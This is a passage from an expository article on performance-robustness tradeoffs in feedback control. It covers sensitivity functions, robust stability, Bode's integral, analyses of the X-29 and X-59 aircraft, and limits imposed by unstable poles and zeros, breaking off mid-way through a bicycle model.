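# Performance and Robustness Tradeoffs in Feedback Control

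## The feedback loop, sensitivity and model error

Feedback control steers a system by measuring what it does, comparing the measurement with what it should be doing, and acting on the difference. Thermostats, autopilots, audio amplifiers and the arms that position disk drive heads all work this way. Engineers use feedback because outside disturbances affect their machines and because they never know exactly how those machines behave. If they knew every gust and every physical constant of an aircraft, they could calculate the movements of its control surfaces in advance and do without the sensors.

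However, Åström (2020), in *Feedback Fundamentals*, lists two drawbacks of feedback: it can make a system unstable, and it feeds measurement noise into the system. A loop that strongly suppresses disturbances also tends to depend heavily on the designer's model, so a modelling error that would hardly matter without feedback can make the loop oscillate. Research on performance and robustness tradeoffs examines how much of one a designer has to give up to get more of the other, and which of these tradeoffs no design can avoid.

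### The loop and its transfer functions

Control engineers call the system under control the plant. A reference r sets the desired value of the plant's output y. The controller C computes an input u from the difference between r and the measured output, and the plant P turns u into y. A disturbance d adds to the output, and sensor noise n corrupts the measurement, so the difference the controller uses is r − y − n.

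Consider a simple plant whose input u and output y are related by dy/dt = −y + u, with time in seconds. With no input, the output decays to zero. If the input is a sine wave, the output settles into a sine wave of the same frequency, but smaller and delayed. The transfer function describes both changes with one complex number per frequency. Writing s for the operation d/dt gives sy = −y + u, so y/u = P(s) = 1/(s + 1). Setting s = jω, where j is the square root of −1 and ω is the frequency in radians per second, gives the frequency response P(jω). At ω = 1, it has magnitude 0.71 and angle −45°, so the output wave is 71% as tall as the input and lags it by an eighth of a cycle.

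A pole is a value of s at which the denominator of the plant's transfer function is zero, and a zero is a value at which the numerator is zero. The plant 1/(s + 1) has a pole at s = −1 and no zeros. Each pole corresponds to a motion the plant makes by itself. The pole at −1 gives exp(−t), which decays, while a pole at a positive number p would give exp(pt), which grows away from equilibrium. The plant (1 − s)/(s + 1)² has a zero at s = 1, and if its input steps up, its output first falls and then rises. The relative degree is the number of poles minus the number of zeros, and it determines how quickly the response falls off at high frequency. Both plants here have relative degree 1, so their responses fall in proportion to 1/ω. With relative degree 2, the response falls in proportion to 1/ω².

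All this assumes that the plant is linear and does not change with time, which is not exactly true of any real machine. In *Feedback Control Theory*, Doyle, Francis and Tannenbaum (1990) defend the assumption because engineers build most systems to be nearly linear, and a good controller keeps them in their nearly linear range.

### Sensitivity and its complement

Write L = PC for the loop transfer function, the change a signal undergoes in one trip through controller and plant. The output is then y = L(r − y − n) + d. Collecting the terms in y and dividing by 1 + L gives

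y = T r − T n + S d, with S = 1/(1 + L) and T = L/(1 + L).

The numerators of the sensitivity function S and the complementary sensitivity function T add up to their common denominator, so S + T = 1 at every frequency, for any plant and controller.

That identity implies a tradeoff. As Chen explains in *Essentials of Control Systems*, rejecting disturbances requires a large |L|, which makes S small, but keeping sensor noise out of the output requires a small |L|, which makes T small. If |S| is 0.1 at some frequency, |T| is at least 0.9 there, and sensor noise at that frequency reaches the output almost undiminished. The two magnitudes can never both be below one half, but they can both be large, because S and T are complex numbers and may point in nearly opposite directions. For instance, L = −0.9 gives S = 10 and T = −9.

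In most loops the designer resolves this conflict by making |S| small at low frequencies and |T| small at high frequencies, because commands and disturbances tend to be slow and sensor noise tends to be fast. For example, the plant 1/(s + 1) with a constant controller gain k = 9 gives S = (s + 1)/(s + 10) and T = 9/(s + 10). Feedback then cuts a constant disturbance to a tenth of its size and a disturbance at 5 rad/s to 46%, but barely reduces one at 1,000 rad/s.

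S also determines how small errors in the plant affect the closed loop. Differentiating T = PC/(1 + PC) with respect to P gives dT/T = S dP/P, so a small relative change in the plant produces a relative change in the response to commands that is S times as large. With k = 9, raising the plant's gain by 10% moves the steady value of T from 0.900 to 0.908, a change of about 0.9% (the formula, exact only for infinitesimal changes, gives 1%). This is how feedback makes good amplifiers out of poor components. When model errors are small, a small S helps the loop both resist disturbances and tolerate those errors, but the two goals conflict when the errors are larger.

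S and T can both be stable even when the feedback loop is not. In Åström's example, the plant is 1/(s − 1), which is unstable, and the controller is (s − 1)/s. The s − 1 factors cancel, so L is 1/s and the response to commands is smooth. But a disturbance at the plant's input reaches the output through P/(1 + L), which is still unstable, so the output can grow as exp(t). Stability of a feedback loop therefore means internal stability, which requires every signal in the loop to stay bounded when the inputs are bounded. This rules out cancelling an unstable pole.

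### Distance from instability

If L equals −1 at some frequency, a wave at that frequency comes back to the controller's input inverted. The subtraction there inverts it again, which restores the original wave, so the oscillation sustains itself. More generally, L(jω) traces a curve in the complex plane as ω runs over all negative and positive values. By the Nyquist criterion, the loop is stable exactly when this curve avoids −1 and circles it counterclockwise once for each unstable pole of L.

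The distance from −1 to the curve at frequency ω is |1 + L(jω)|, which is 1/|S(jω)|. So the peak sensitivity Ms, the largest value of |S| over all frequencies, is the inverse of the shortest distance from −1 to the curve. The loop therefore amplifies disturbances most at the frequency where it is closest to instability.

Engineers traditionally express this safety as two margins. The gain margin is the factor by which the loop's gain can rise before instability, and the phase margin is the extra phase lag the loop can tolerate. Ms gives a lower bound on each. The curve stays out of a disk of radius 1/Ms around −1, so it cannot cross the real axis between −1 and −1 + 1/Ms, and the gain margin is therefore at least Ms/(Ms − 1). Where the curve crosses the unit circle, the chord from the crossing point to −1 has length at least 1/Ms, so the phase margin is at least 2 arcsin(1/(2Ms)).

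| Ms | Shortest distance from −1 | Gain margin, at least | Phase margin, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 2 | 29° |
| 1.6 | 0.63 | 2.7 | 36° |
| 1.4 | 0.71 | 3.5 | 42° |
| 1 | 1.00 | unlimited | 60° |

Doyle and his co-authors give 2 as a typical upper bound for Ms. The gain and phase margins calculated from Ms are guaranteed minimums, and a particular loop may have larger ones. For example, Seiler, Packard and Gahinet (2020), in *An Introduction to Disk Margins*, find a gain margin of 3.6 and a phase margin of 29.1° for L = 25/(s³ + 10s² + 10s + 10). This loop's Ms is about 2.5, which on its own guarantees a gain margin of only 1.7 and a phase margin of only 23°.

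Good gain and phase margins do not guarantee that the Nyquist curve stays far from −1. Seiler and his co-authors also construct a seventh-order loop with a phase margin of 45°, whose gain can rise by a factor of 2.1 or fall to a fifth before the loop becomes unstable. Its curve still passes close to −1, so a small change in gain and phase together destabilizes it, though a much larger change in either alone would not. Hand-designed controllers were usually too simple to have this problem. Automated optimization over a rich class of controllers can produce it, and may improve both classical margins in the process.

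Ms is a special case of the H-infinity norm. For a stable transfer function G, this norm, written ‖G‖∞, is the peak of |G(jω)| over all frequencies, so Ms = ‖S‖∞. The norm is also the worst-case gain over input signals, where a signal's size is the square root of its energy and its energy is the integral of its square over time. Energy adds up across frequencies, and G multiplies the energy at ω by |G(jω)|², so the output's size is at most ‖G‖∞ times the input's. An input concentrated near the peak comes arbitrarily close to this bound.

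### When the model is wrong

The engineer designs the controller for a nominal model, which always differs from the real machine, usually more at high frequency. Seiler and colleagues compare a simple design model with the measured responses of many Seagate hard disk drives. The model fits well up to 2 or 3 rad/s on a normalized frequency scale. Beyond that, the drives scatter around it in both gain and phase.

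A standard way to describe such scatter is to replace the single plant P with a family, P(1 + WΔ). Here W is a fixed transfer function whose magnitude gives the largest relative error expected at each frequency, and Δ is any stable transfer function with |Δ| ≤ 1. The true plant must also have the same unstable poles as the nominal one. At each frequency, the ratio of true to nominal plant then lies in a disk of radius |W| around 1. If |W| = 0.2, the gain may be off by up to 20% and the phase by up to about 11.5°.

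When does one controller stabilize the whole family? Picture the block Δ taken out of the loop. A signal leaving Δ passes through W, goes round the nominal loop and arrives back at Δ's input multiplied by −WT. So the uncertain system amounts to a loop with just two blocks in it, Δ and −WT. If |WT| < 1 at every frequency, the signal shrinks on each circuit whatever Δ is, and no oscillation can build up. This is the small-gain argument. The algebra agrees with it:

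1 + (1 + WΔ)L = (1 + L)(1 + WΔT).

The factor 1 + L comes from the nominal loop, which is assumed stable, and 1 + WΔT cannot reach zero while |WT| < 1. If |WT| reaches 1 at some frequency, some admissible Δ has the size and phase to make WΔT equal to −1 there, and the loop is no longer stable. The condition ‖WT‖∞ < 1 is therefore both necessary and sufficient for the loop to be stable for every plant in this family.

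The plant 1/(s + 1) with controller k shows what the test adds. On the nominal model there is no tradeoff at all: the loop is stable for every positive k, Ms is 1, and a larger k means better rejection of disturbances at every frequency. Now suppose the real plant also contains a delay of up to 0.1 seconds. A delay τ multiplies P by exp(−jωτ), so the relative error is exp(−jωτ) − 1, which is tiny for slow waves and reaches 2 where the delay turns the wave upside down. Doyle and colleagues cover this error with W = 0.21s/(0.1s + 1), a weight that falls short by less than 0.2%, around 30 rad/s. Since T = k/(s + 1 + k), the product |WT| peaks at ω = √(10(1 + k)), and the peak is

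‖WT‖∞ = 0.21k/(1.1 + 0.1k).

This is below 1 exactly when k < 10, so the gain of 9 passes the test, with a value of 0.945. The nominal model put no upper limit on k. The test does, and this also limits performance, because any controller of this type that passes leaves more than 1/11 of a constant disturbance in the output.

The ceiling is real but lower than necessary. For a delay of exactly 0.1 seconds, a direct calculation puts the onset of oscillation at a gain a little above 16. Between 10 and 16, the loop would work even though it fails the test, because the disk contains errors that no delay can produce. Control engineers call the performance lost this way conservatism. A closer-fitting W does not remove it entirely. Goodwin, Graebe and Salgado (2000) apply the test to the loop 0.5/(s(s + 1)²), using the exact magnitude of the delay error, and find that delays up to about 1.5 seconds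 pass, although the loop's phase margin allows 1.8 seconds. The gap remains because the test covers errors of that magnitude with any phase. Methods that exploit the known structure of an error can narrow such gaps.

### Three requirements

Performance and robustness cover three requirements, and a loop can meet some without meeting the others. Designers usually specify performance as an upper bound on |S| at each frequency. If W₁ is the inverse of that bound, nominal performance means that |W₁S| < 1 at all frequencies when the plant matches the nominal model. Robust stability means that the loop is stable for every plant in the family, even if it performs badly, and the condition for this is |WT| < 1. Robust performance means that |S| stays below the bound for every plant in the family.

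A loop can satisfy the conditions for nominal performance and robust stability and still miss robust performance. An error WΔ changes S into S/(1 + WΔT), and the worst Δ shrinks the denominator to 1 − |WT|. The condition for robust performance is therefore

|W₁S| + |WT| < 1 at every frequency.

In the loop with k = 9, |S| is 0.46 at 5 rad/s and |WT| is 0.76. The worst plant in the family has |S| = 0.46/0.24, or about 1.9, so it could nearly double a disturbance that the nominal loop halves. An actual delay of 0.1 seconds would give |S| = 0.57, which is still worse than the nominal value, but most of the increase from 0.46 to 1.9 is again due to conservatism.

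Model error also limits the frequencies at which a controller can be guaranteed to reduce disturbances. At any frequency where |W| ≥ 1, the family includes a plant whose response is zero. Feedback through that plant has no effect at that frequency, so S = 1. For the weight above, |W| passes 1 at 5.4 rad/s.

### One frequency or many

The identity S + T = 1 and the conditions on W and W₁ apply at each frequency separately. If these were the only constraints, a designer could make |S| tiny up to some frequency and |T| tiny just above it, with no penalty in between.

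Other constraints link S at different frequencies. A stable S is analytic in the right half of the complex plane (it has a complex derivative there), so its values along the frequency axis depend on one another. Making |L| fall steeply adds phase lag, and lag near the frequency where |L| = 1 moves L towards −1, where |S| is large. Engineers call the result the waterbed effect, because pushing |S| down in one frequency range raises it in another. Bode's integral, named after the Bell Labs engineer Hendrik Bode, expresses this tradeoff as an exact balance when L has relative degree 2 or more.

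The loop 9/(s + 1) has a relative degree of 1, which allows its |S| to stay below 1 at every frequency. Few physical loops keep |S| below 1 everywhere once the model includes their actuators, sensors and delays. Adding the omitted 0.1-second delay to this loop raises its Ms to about 2.5, with the peak near 14 rad/s.

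## Pitch control of the X-29 and X-59: Bode's sensitivity integral

The X-29 was an experimental aircraft with forward-swept wings, which NASA and the US Air Force flew 374 times between 1984 and 1992. It could not fly without its control computers, because in some conditions a small pitching motion would have grown as exp(6t), doubling every 0.12 seconds. Several design teams tried and failed to find a controller that met the military's stability margin requirements. Gunter Stein, an engineer at Honeywell, which supplied the control hardware and software, explained why in the lecture *Respect the Unstable* (1989), using only a few numbers about the aircraft and an integral that goes back to Bode.

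### What the integral states

Suppose that the closed loop is stable, that L has relative degree 2 or more, and that L has unstable poles p₁, p₂ and so on. Then

∫₀^∞ ln|S(jω)| dω = π (Re p₁ + Re p₂ + …).

If L has no unstable poles, the right side is zero. Feedback reduces disturbances where ln|S| is negative and amplifies them where it is positive. For every stabilizing controller, a plot of ln|S| on a linear frequency axis therefore has equal areas above and below zero when L is stable, and more area above zero than below when L is unstable.

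Bode's statement of 1945 covered only stable L, as Ruth, Lebsock and Dennehy note in *What's New is What's Old*. Bode was designing amplifiers. Seron, Braslavsky and Goodwin (1997) write in *Fundamental Limitations in Filtering and Control* that Isaac Horowitz interpreted Bode's results for control systems in the 1960s and that the extension to unstable plants came later. Stein (2003) recalls first encountering the unstable case at a conference in 1983. He compares the integral of ln|S| to dirt, which a designer can shovel from one frequency to another but never remove.

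This balance did not apply to the loop 9/(s + 1) from the previous section because its relative degree is 1. Adding an actuator that takes about 0.1 seconds to respond multiplies L by 10/(s + 10) and raises the relative degree to 2. |S| then rises above 1 at 7.4 rad/s and peaks at 1.35 near 12 rad/s, and the areas of ln |S| above and below zero are equal.

Ruth and his co-authors show the same effect in a controller for a satellite's reaction wheel, a spinning wheel whose changes of speed turn the spacecraft. The loop is stable without feedback, so the integral is zero. They varied the controller's bandwidth from 50% to 150% of its nominal value:

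| Bandwidth, relative to nominal | Ms | Phase margin |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.34 | 61° |
| 75% | 1.58 | 53° |
| 100% | 1.92 | 44° |
| 125% | 2.43 | 35° |
| 150% | 3.29 | 26° |

The faster designs suppressed slow friction torques better, by about 5 to 10 decibels (a factor of roughly 2 to 3), but they amplified disturbances between 1 and 2 rad/s. A satellite with strong disturbances in that range may point most accurately with a bandwidth well below the maximum its stability margins allow.

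### Why it is true

The proof relies on S being analytic in the right half-plane, which it is whenever the closed loop is stable. We start with the case where L has no unstable poles. S is zero only where L is infinite, so S has no zeros in the right half-plane, and ln S is analytic there too. By Cauchy's theorem, the integral of ln S is then zero around the closed path that runs up the imaginary axis from −jR to jR and returns along a semicircle of radius R through the right half-plane.

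On the semicircle L is small, so ln S = −ln(1 + L) is close to −L. With relative degree 2 or more, L shrinks at least as fast as 1/R², while the length of the semicircle grows only as R. The semicircle's contribution therefore vanishes as R grows, so the integral along the imaginary axis must also be zero. Since S(−jω) is the complex conjugate of S(jω), the angles of S at negative and positive frequencies cancel, leaving twice the integral of ln|S| over positive frequencies.

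An unstable pole p of L makes S(p) zero and ln S infinite there. Chen (2023), in *Proofs of Bode's Integral Theorem*, keeps the path clear of p with a detour. For a real p, the path leaves the imaginary axis at the origin, runs along the real axis to p, goes around it in a small circle and comes back on the other side. The circle contributes nothing as it shrinks. But near p, S behaves like a multiple of s − p, whose angle changes by 2π on the way around. As a result, ln S differs by 2πj between the outward and return legs, and over a length p this adds up to −2πjp. The integral along the imaginary axis has to cancel that, so it equals 2πjp, and dividing by 2j gives πp. (This step is easy to get wrong: MacMynowski and Asimakapoulos (2010), in *Contour integral in derivation of Bode's integral formula is analyzed incorrectly*, corrected it in a textbook by Åström and Murray.)

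Frazzoli (2011), in *Bode's Sensitivity Integral*, avoids the detour by multiplying S by (s + p)/(s − p). This factor removes the zero at p and has magnitude 1 on the imaginary axis, so ln|S| does not change there. The term πp comes from the semicircle instead.

### Relative degree one and sampled loops

At relative degree 1, L falls only as κ/s, where κ is the limit of sL(s) for large s, and the semicircle's contribution no longer vanishes. Frazzoli shows that it adds −πκ/2 to the right side. For 9/(s + 1), κ is 9 and the integral is −14.1, so |S| can stay below 1 at all frequencies. This is possible even for an unstable plant. With the plant 1/(s − 1) and a constant gain k, the integral is π − πk/2. At k = 2, |S| is exactly 1 at every frequency, and any higher gain brings it below 1 everywhere. A single lag in the actuator or sensor raises the relative degree to 2, and |S| must then exceed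 1 at some frequencies.

In *Bode's Sensitivity Integral Constraints*, Emami-Naeini and de Roover (2019) interpret the integral as a measure of how much feedback speeds up a system. For a stable L, they show that it equals (π/2)(sum of closed-loop poles − sum of open-loop poles). In the loop 9/(s + 1), feedback moves the pole from −1 to −10, so the integral is −9π/2, or −14.1 again. In their example, L = (s + 1)/s², feedback moves two poles from 0 to −0.5 ± 0.87j, and the integral is −π/2.

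This interpretation is informative mainly at relative degree 1. At higher relative degrees, feedback can move individual poles but cannot change their sum, because the numerator of L has too low a degree to affect the coefficient that determines the sum. The difference between the open-loop and closed-loop sums is then zero, and the integral depends only on the unstable open-loop poles.

Most controllers now run on computers, which measure and act at regular intervals. Emami-Naeini and de Roover treat such loops in a companion paper. A discrete-time pole is unstable if its magnitude exceeds 1. If the loop contains at least one sampling step of delay, the integral of ln|S| over one full turn of the unit circle equals 2π times the sum of ln|p| over the unstable poles. One of their examples, a magnetic levitation system, has an unstable pole of magnitude 1.2214, so the integral is 1.2566. The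 frequency range is finite, and the average of ln|S| over it is ln 1.2214, so no controller can bring Ms below 1.22.

### Available bandwidth

In continuous time the integral alone does not force |S| to be large anywhere, because it runs over an infinite range of frequencies. For the X-29 with p = 6, the area above zero must exceed the area below it by 6π, or 18.8. A designer who ignored the area below zero could accommodate this with |S| = 1.05 at all frequencies up to about 390 rad/s, and with a still smaller amplification over a wider range. (Plants with right-half-plane zeros do not allow this even in principle, since they obey a weighted integral in which high frequencies count for little.)

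Stein objects that real hardware cannot spread the excess so thinly. If |S| is 1.05, L lies at a distance of 0.95 from −1, so it must have a magnitude of at least 0.05 and point in nearly the right direction. L would have to meet both conditions all the way to 390 rad/s. But engineers do not know the phase of a physical loop well enough at high frequencies, and can only make sure that its magnitude falls quickly.

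Stein therefore defines the available bandwidth Ωa as the frequency up to which the designer can keep the loop close to its nominal design. Beyond Ωa, the designer can guarantee only that |L| stays below a bound that falls as 1/ω². The integral of ln|S| from 0 to Ωa then equals πp plus a small error, so ln|S| averages about πp/Ωa over this range. Its peak cannot be lower than its average, so Ms is at least about exp(πp/Ωa).

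The error is smaller the further |L| has fallen at Ωa. If |L| is 0.1 at 40 rad/s and falls as 1/ω² from there, the frequencies above 40 rad/s can change the integral by up to 4 in either direction, about a fifth of the X-29's 18.8.

### Stein's calculation for the X-29

A loop must also suppress slow disturbances and follow commands, and this adds to the excess. Stein assumed a simple shape for |S|:

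- up to a frequency Ω1, |S| rises in proportion to frequency, as Ms ω/Ω1;
- from Ω1 to Ωa, it stays at Ms;
- above Ωa, it is 1.

The plateau keeps the peak as low as possible for a given area. The integral of ln x from 0 to 1 is −1, so the rising part contributes Ω1(ln Ms − 1). The plateau contributes (Ωa − Ω1) ln Ms, and the rest contributes nothing. Setting the total equal to πp gives Ωa ln Ms − Ω1 = πp, or

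Ms = exp[(πp + Ω1)/Ωa].

An aircraft is unstable in pitch when its lift acts ahead of its centre of gravity. If the nose rises, lift increases and pushes the nose up further. Designers may choose this layout because a stable aircraft needs a tail that pushes downwards to balance it, which reduces total lift and adds weight. The X-29's designers wanted it to be slightly unstable at supersonic speed. But the point where lift acts moves forward when an aircraft slows below the speed of sound, so the X-29 was much more unstable in subsonic flight, with p as high as 6 rad/s.

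To find the available bandwidth, Ωa, Stein went through the components of the loop. The sensors worked up to about 120 rad/s and the actuators up to about 70, while the airflow over the control surfaces was predictable up to about 100. The computers, which updated their commands 80 times a second, could pass signals faithfully up to 30 or 40 rad/s. The fuselage of a fighter-sized aircraft begins to bend at around 40 rad/s, though the exact frequency shifts with fuel and load. Stein took Ωa to be 40 rad/s.

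With Ω1 = 3 rad/s, the formula gives Ms = exp(21.85/40), or 1.73, which guarantees a phase margin of 34°. The military specification required 45°, and required the loop to remain stable if its gain doubled or halved. Nearly all of the peak is due to the instability. With Ω1 = 0, Ms would still be 1.60 and the guaranteed phase margin 36°. To guarantee 45° with Ω1 = 3 rad/s, the X-29 would have needed an available bandwidth of at least 82 rad/s or an unstable pole no faster than 2.5 rad/s.

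Ms gives only lower bounds on the gain and phase margins, so a low bound does not prove that 45° was out of reach. Stein supported his conclusion in two other ways. He rounded the corners of his shape until it corresponded to a real transfer function, solved for L, and found a phase margin of 35°. He also found that this L closely matched loops measured in flight. The X-29 flew because the authorities relaxed the specification for it. Stein suggests as a rule of thumb that the available bandwidth should be at least ten times the unstable pole, but for the X-29 the ratio was under seven.

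He thought the teams had relied on automated design methods, which kept them from seeing the difficulty until late in the project. They argued heatedly about what the others were doing wrong, when a short calculation at the start would have shown that any design would be marginal.

### NASA's reanalysis

In *Bounds on Robustness Limitations for Unstable Aircraft Using the Bode Sensitivity Integral*, Grauer checked this calculation against detailed linear models of the X-29. He rebuilt six models from NASA documents, covering three flight conditions, each with the normal digital controller and with the analog backup. The models include the actuators, sensors, filters and time delays. The table compares their peak sensitivities with those that Stein's formula gives for Ω1 = 3 and Ωa = 40 rad/s. Its last column gives the factors by which the loop gain can change before the loop becomes unstable.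 The gain has a lower limit as well as an upper one because an unstable aircraft needs a minimum amount of feedback to stay in the air.

| Flight condition and controller | p, rad/s | Ms, formula | Ms, model | Phase margin | Stable gain factors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mach 0.26, digital | 1.51 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 49° | 0.33 to 4.7 |
| Mach 0.26, analog | 1.52 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 46° | 0.47 to 10 |
| Mach 0.70, digital | 2.86 | 1.3 | 1.8 | 45° | 0.37 to 2.5 |
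| Mach 0.70, analog | 3.05 | 1.4 | 1.7 | 39° | 0.40 to 3.1 |
| Mach 0.90, digital | 5.12 | 1.6 | 2.7 | 35° | 0.46 to 1.8 |
| Mach 0.90, analog | 5.18 | 1.6 | 2.0 | 35° | 0.61 to 2.1 |

The peaks grow with the instability, as Stein's argument implies, and both controllers miss the specification at Mach 0.90. But every model is less robust than the formula suggests, partly because an actual |S| has a rounded hump instead of a plateau.

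Grauer found that Stein's reasons for the 40 rad/s figure did not hold. According to NASA's documents, the X-29's first bending modes are at about 70 rad/s, and the filters that suppress them start at 68 rad/s. The computer did run at 80 Hz, but it alternated between pitch and the other axes, so each control law ran at 40 Hz. That rate can represent signals up to 126 rad/s, which Grauer considers sufficient. The actuator was the slowest part of the hardware, with a pole at 20.2 rad/s.

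He added the parts of the analog controller at Mach 0.70 in stages to see how a loop with such an actuator could have an available bandwidth of 40 rad/s. At each stage he fitted Stein's shape to the computed |S|. With only the basic controller, actuators and airframe, the fitted Ωa was about 25 rad/s and the phase margin was 40°. The pitch-rate sensor and the filters added lag, which reduced Ωa to 16 rad/s and the phase margin to 25°. The X-29's engineers had compensated for this lag with a lead network, a filter that advances the phase over a range of frequencies. With this network, Ωa rose to about 40 rad/s and the phase margin to 39°.

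At all three stages, Grauer integrated ln|S| numerically over 100,000 frequencies between 10⁻¹⁰ and 10⁵ rad/s and got 9.5872 each time. This is π times the frequency of the unstable pole, 3.0517 rad/s. The lead network lowered the peak of |S| by spreading the same total over a wider range of frequencies.

He concludes that 40 rad/s was an appropriate value, but that it resulted from the actuator and the lead network together. The available bandwidth therefore depends on the controller, whereas Stein had defined it as a property of the hardware, fixed before design begins. An engineer who had used the actuator's 20 rad/s early on would have been far too pessimistic. For p = 6 and Ω1 = 3, the formula would have given an Ms of 3.0 and a guaranteed phase margin of only 19°.

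Stein and Grauer may be measuring somewhat different things, however. Stein's Ωa is the frequency up to which a designer could shape the loop, while Grauer's fitted value, which may be lower, is how far a particular controller did so. If so, the lead network used bandwidth that the hardware already had, and Stein's definition would still hold. But this interpretation doesn't help an engineer who needs a number before there is a controller to fit.

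The fitted values were not consistent across the six models either, with Ωa ranging from 16 to 39 rad/s and Ω1 from 0.9 to 12.6 rad/s. Grauer also fitted the formula directly to the six pairs of p and Ms, which gave Ωa = 21.4 and Ω1 = 1.9 rad/s on average. A curve that bounds the six models from below has Ωa = 29.5 and Ω1 = 3.5 rad/s. Even this most favourable curve gives an Ms of 2.1 at p = 6, well above Stein's 1.73.

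### The X-59

Grauer did this study because of the X-59, which NASA developed with Lockheed Martin to fly faster than sound with a quieter sonic boom. As with the X-29, the engineers had trouble meeting the usual military margins in parts of the flight envelope, so they worked out lower requirements suited to the aircraft and its mission.

In its least stable condition, the X-59 has a pole at 3.1 rad/s and diverges only about half as fast as the X-29. But its structure starts to bend at 33 rad/s, about half the X-29's frequency, so its engineers could not simply add lead as the X-29's engineers had. Both aircraft use the same type of actuator. Grauer says one might guess from the hardware alone that Ωa is about 25 rad/s and Ω1 is between 1 and 10 rad/s.

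Grauer tested that guess on linear models for 203 flight conditions, all with the centre of gravity far aft, where the aircraft is most unstable. The guess was too optimistic, giving an Ms between 1.5 and 2.2 for the worst pole, compared with 2.7 from the average curve through the 203 models (Ωa = 23.3 and Ω1 = 13.0 rad/s). Fitting the shape of |S| at a single flight condition also failed. At Mach 1.39 and 52,300 feet, Stein's straight-line shape gave an Ωa of 15.7 rad/s, which Grauer considers too low, and a smoothed version gave 31.1 rad/s, which he considers too high.

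Yet when he computed the gain and phase margins directly from the models, he found them acceptable. The phase margin was around 40° over much of the flight envelope, although an Ms of 2.5 would guarantee only 23°. Analyses that varied several signals at once revealed no hidden weakness. However, the margins were acceptable by the lowered requirements, and the same models had difficulty meeting the traditional ones.

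Grauer finds Stein's formula useful for understanding why unstable aircraft are hard to control, but too imprecise to set limits for a design. He still prefers detailed linear models, direct calculation of margins and simulations with randomly varied parameters for that. His check confirmed the integral itself to five figures. The formula is imprecise because Ωa appears in an exponent and he could not determine it reliably from either the hardware or the fits.

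### When the actuators saturate

This analysis assumes a linear plant, but a control surface has a limited range and speed. Stein points out that limited control cannot stabilize an unstable plant from every starting condition. In the simplest case, dx/dt = px + u, where the control u is limited to between −U and U. Once x exceeds U/p, the controller can no longer offset px, and x diverges.

Limits on actuator speed have a similar effect. To follow a sine wave of amplitude A and frequency ω, an actuator must reach a speed of Aω. If its top speed is R, it can follow the wave only up to the frequency R/A, so doubling the amplitude halves the available bandwidth. When Stein simulated his X-29 loop with such a limit, it responded normally to small commands, though with an overshoot of about 100%. The simulated aircraft went out of control when the command was slightly larger than the one that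 saturated the actuators.

He connects this with the Saab JAS 39 Gripen, an unstable fighter whose motions diverge about half as fast as the X-29's. A prototype crashed while landing on 2 February 1989. Investigators attributed the accident to unstable oscillations involving actuator saturation, and Saab redesigned the control laws.

In his lecture that year, Stein expected such a redesign to bring only limited improvement. Designers can allow for saturation by assuming a lower available bandwidth, but the integral then requires the controller to amplify disturbances more. For p = 3 and Ω1 = 3, lowering Ωa from 40 to 20 rad/s raises Ms from 1.36 to 1.86. The redesigned Gripen crashed in August 1993 for similar reasons. A further redesign succeeded, and by 1996 Saab had delivered 30 aircraft.

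Stein sees the same mechanism in the Chernobyl accident of 1986, though he stresses that this is his own simplified interpretation. At low power the reactor was unstable, because more steam in its tubes strengthened the reaction, which made more steam. Regulations forbade sustained operation in that range, and the operators had planned a test just above it. But one of them neglected to engage the automatic power control, and the power fell far below the limit. The operators switched off automatic shutdown circuits and went ahead with the test anyway. When steam began to build up, the controller inserted all the control rods available to it at their maximum speed, which was too slow. Stein estimates from the recorded rise in power that the unstable pole was between 1.5 and 2 rad/s, at most a third of the X-29's.

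## Balancing sticks and steering bicycles: unstable poles, zeros and delays

Stein's estimate for the X-29 depended on the available bandwidth, which Grauer could not determine reliably. Some plants have limits that do not depend on the available bandwidth. If a plant has an unstable pole together with a right-half-plane zero or a delay, a short calculation gives a lower bound on the peak of |S| or |T| that holds for any linear controller and any actuators. Two standard examples are a rear-steered bicycle and a stick balanced on the palm.

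### Fixed values of S and T

A controller must not cancel an unstable pole p, as Åström's example showed, and it must not cancel a right-half-plane zero either. A plant with a zero at z blocks the input exp(zt), because the input's effects on the output cancel. A controller with a pole at z would generate this input, so its command to the actuator would grow without limit while the output showed no sign of the growth.

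Internal stability rules out both cancellations, so L must be infinite at p and zero at z. Substituting these values into the definitions of S and T gives

S(p) = 0, T(p) = 1, S(z) = 1, T(z) = 0.

These equations, called interpolation constraints, hold for every stabilizing controller. However, p and z lie inside the right half-plane, while the response to a sine wave depends on S and T along the half-plane's edge, the imaginary axis. The maximum modulus principle connects the two: if a transfer function G is stable, |G| at any point in the right half-plane is no larger than its peak on the imaginary axis.

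### Lower bounds on the peaks

Applied directly to S(z) = 1, the principle shows only that Ms is at least 1. An unstable pole makes the bound stronger. Multiply S by (s + p)/(s − p), the factor Frazzoli used to remove the zero of S at p. The product is still stable and has the same peak as S, but at z it equals (z + p)/(z − p). Therefore

Ms ≥ |z + p|/|z − p|.

This bound depends only on the ratio of z to p. Ms must be at least 1.2 if z is ten times p, and at least 3 if z is twice p. As z approaches p, the bound goes to infinity, and at z = p no controller can stabilize the plant.

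A delay τ puts a factor exp(−sτ) into L and T. Multiplying T by exp(sτ) removes this factor without changing |T| on the imaginary axis. The product equals exp(pτ) at p, so

‖T‖∞ ≥ exp(pτ).

If a plant has an unstable pole p and a delay τ, a deviation grows by a factor of exp(pτ) before the controller can react, and the peak of |T| is at least this large. If the plant also has a right-half-plane zero z, the two effects multiply, and the peak of |T| is at least exp(pτ)|z + p|/|z − p|. Since S + T = 1, the peaks of |S| and |T| differ by at most 1, so a long delay also makes the peak of |S| large.

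### A bicycle that steers with its rear wheel

Some designers of recumbent bicycles have wanted to drive the front wheel and steer with the rear one, which would simplify the transmission. Åström, Klein and Lennartsson (2005), in *Bicycle Dynamics and Control*, repeat the story of a motorcycle with this layout that the US Department of Transportation commissioned as a safe design but that nobody could ride.

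Their simplest model treats a bicycle as an inverted pendulum that moves forward at a constant speed V. For a bicycle with front-wheel steering, the tilt φ and the steering angle δ obey

J d²φ/dt² = mghφ + (mVh/b)(Vδ + a dδ/dt),

with the sign of δ chosen so that both steering terms act in the same direction. Here m is the mass of bicycle and rider, J their moment of inertia, h the height of their centre of mass, a its distance from the unsteered wheel, and b the distance between the wheels. The term Vδ arises because the bicycle follows a curve. The term a dδ/dt arises because turning the handlebars swings the bicycle sideways.

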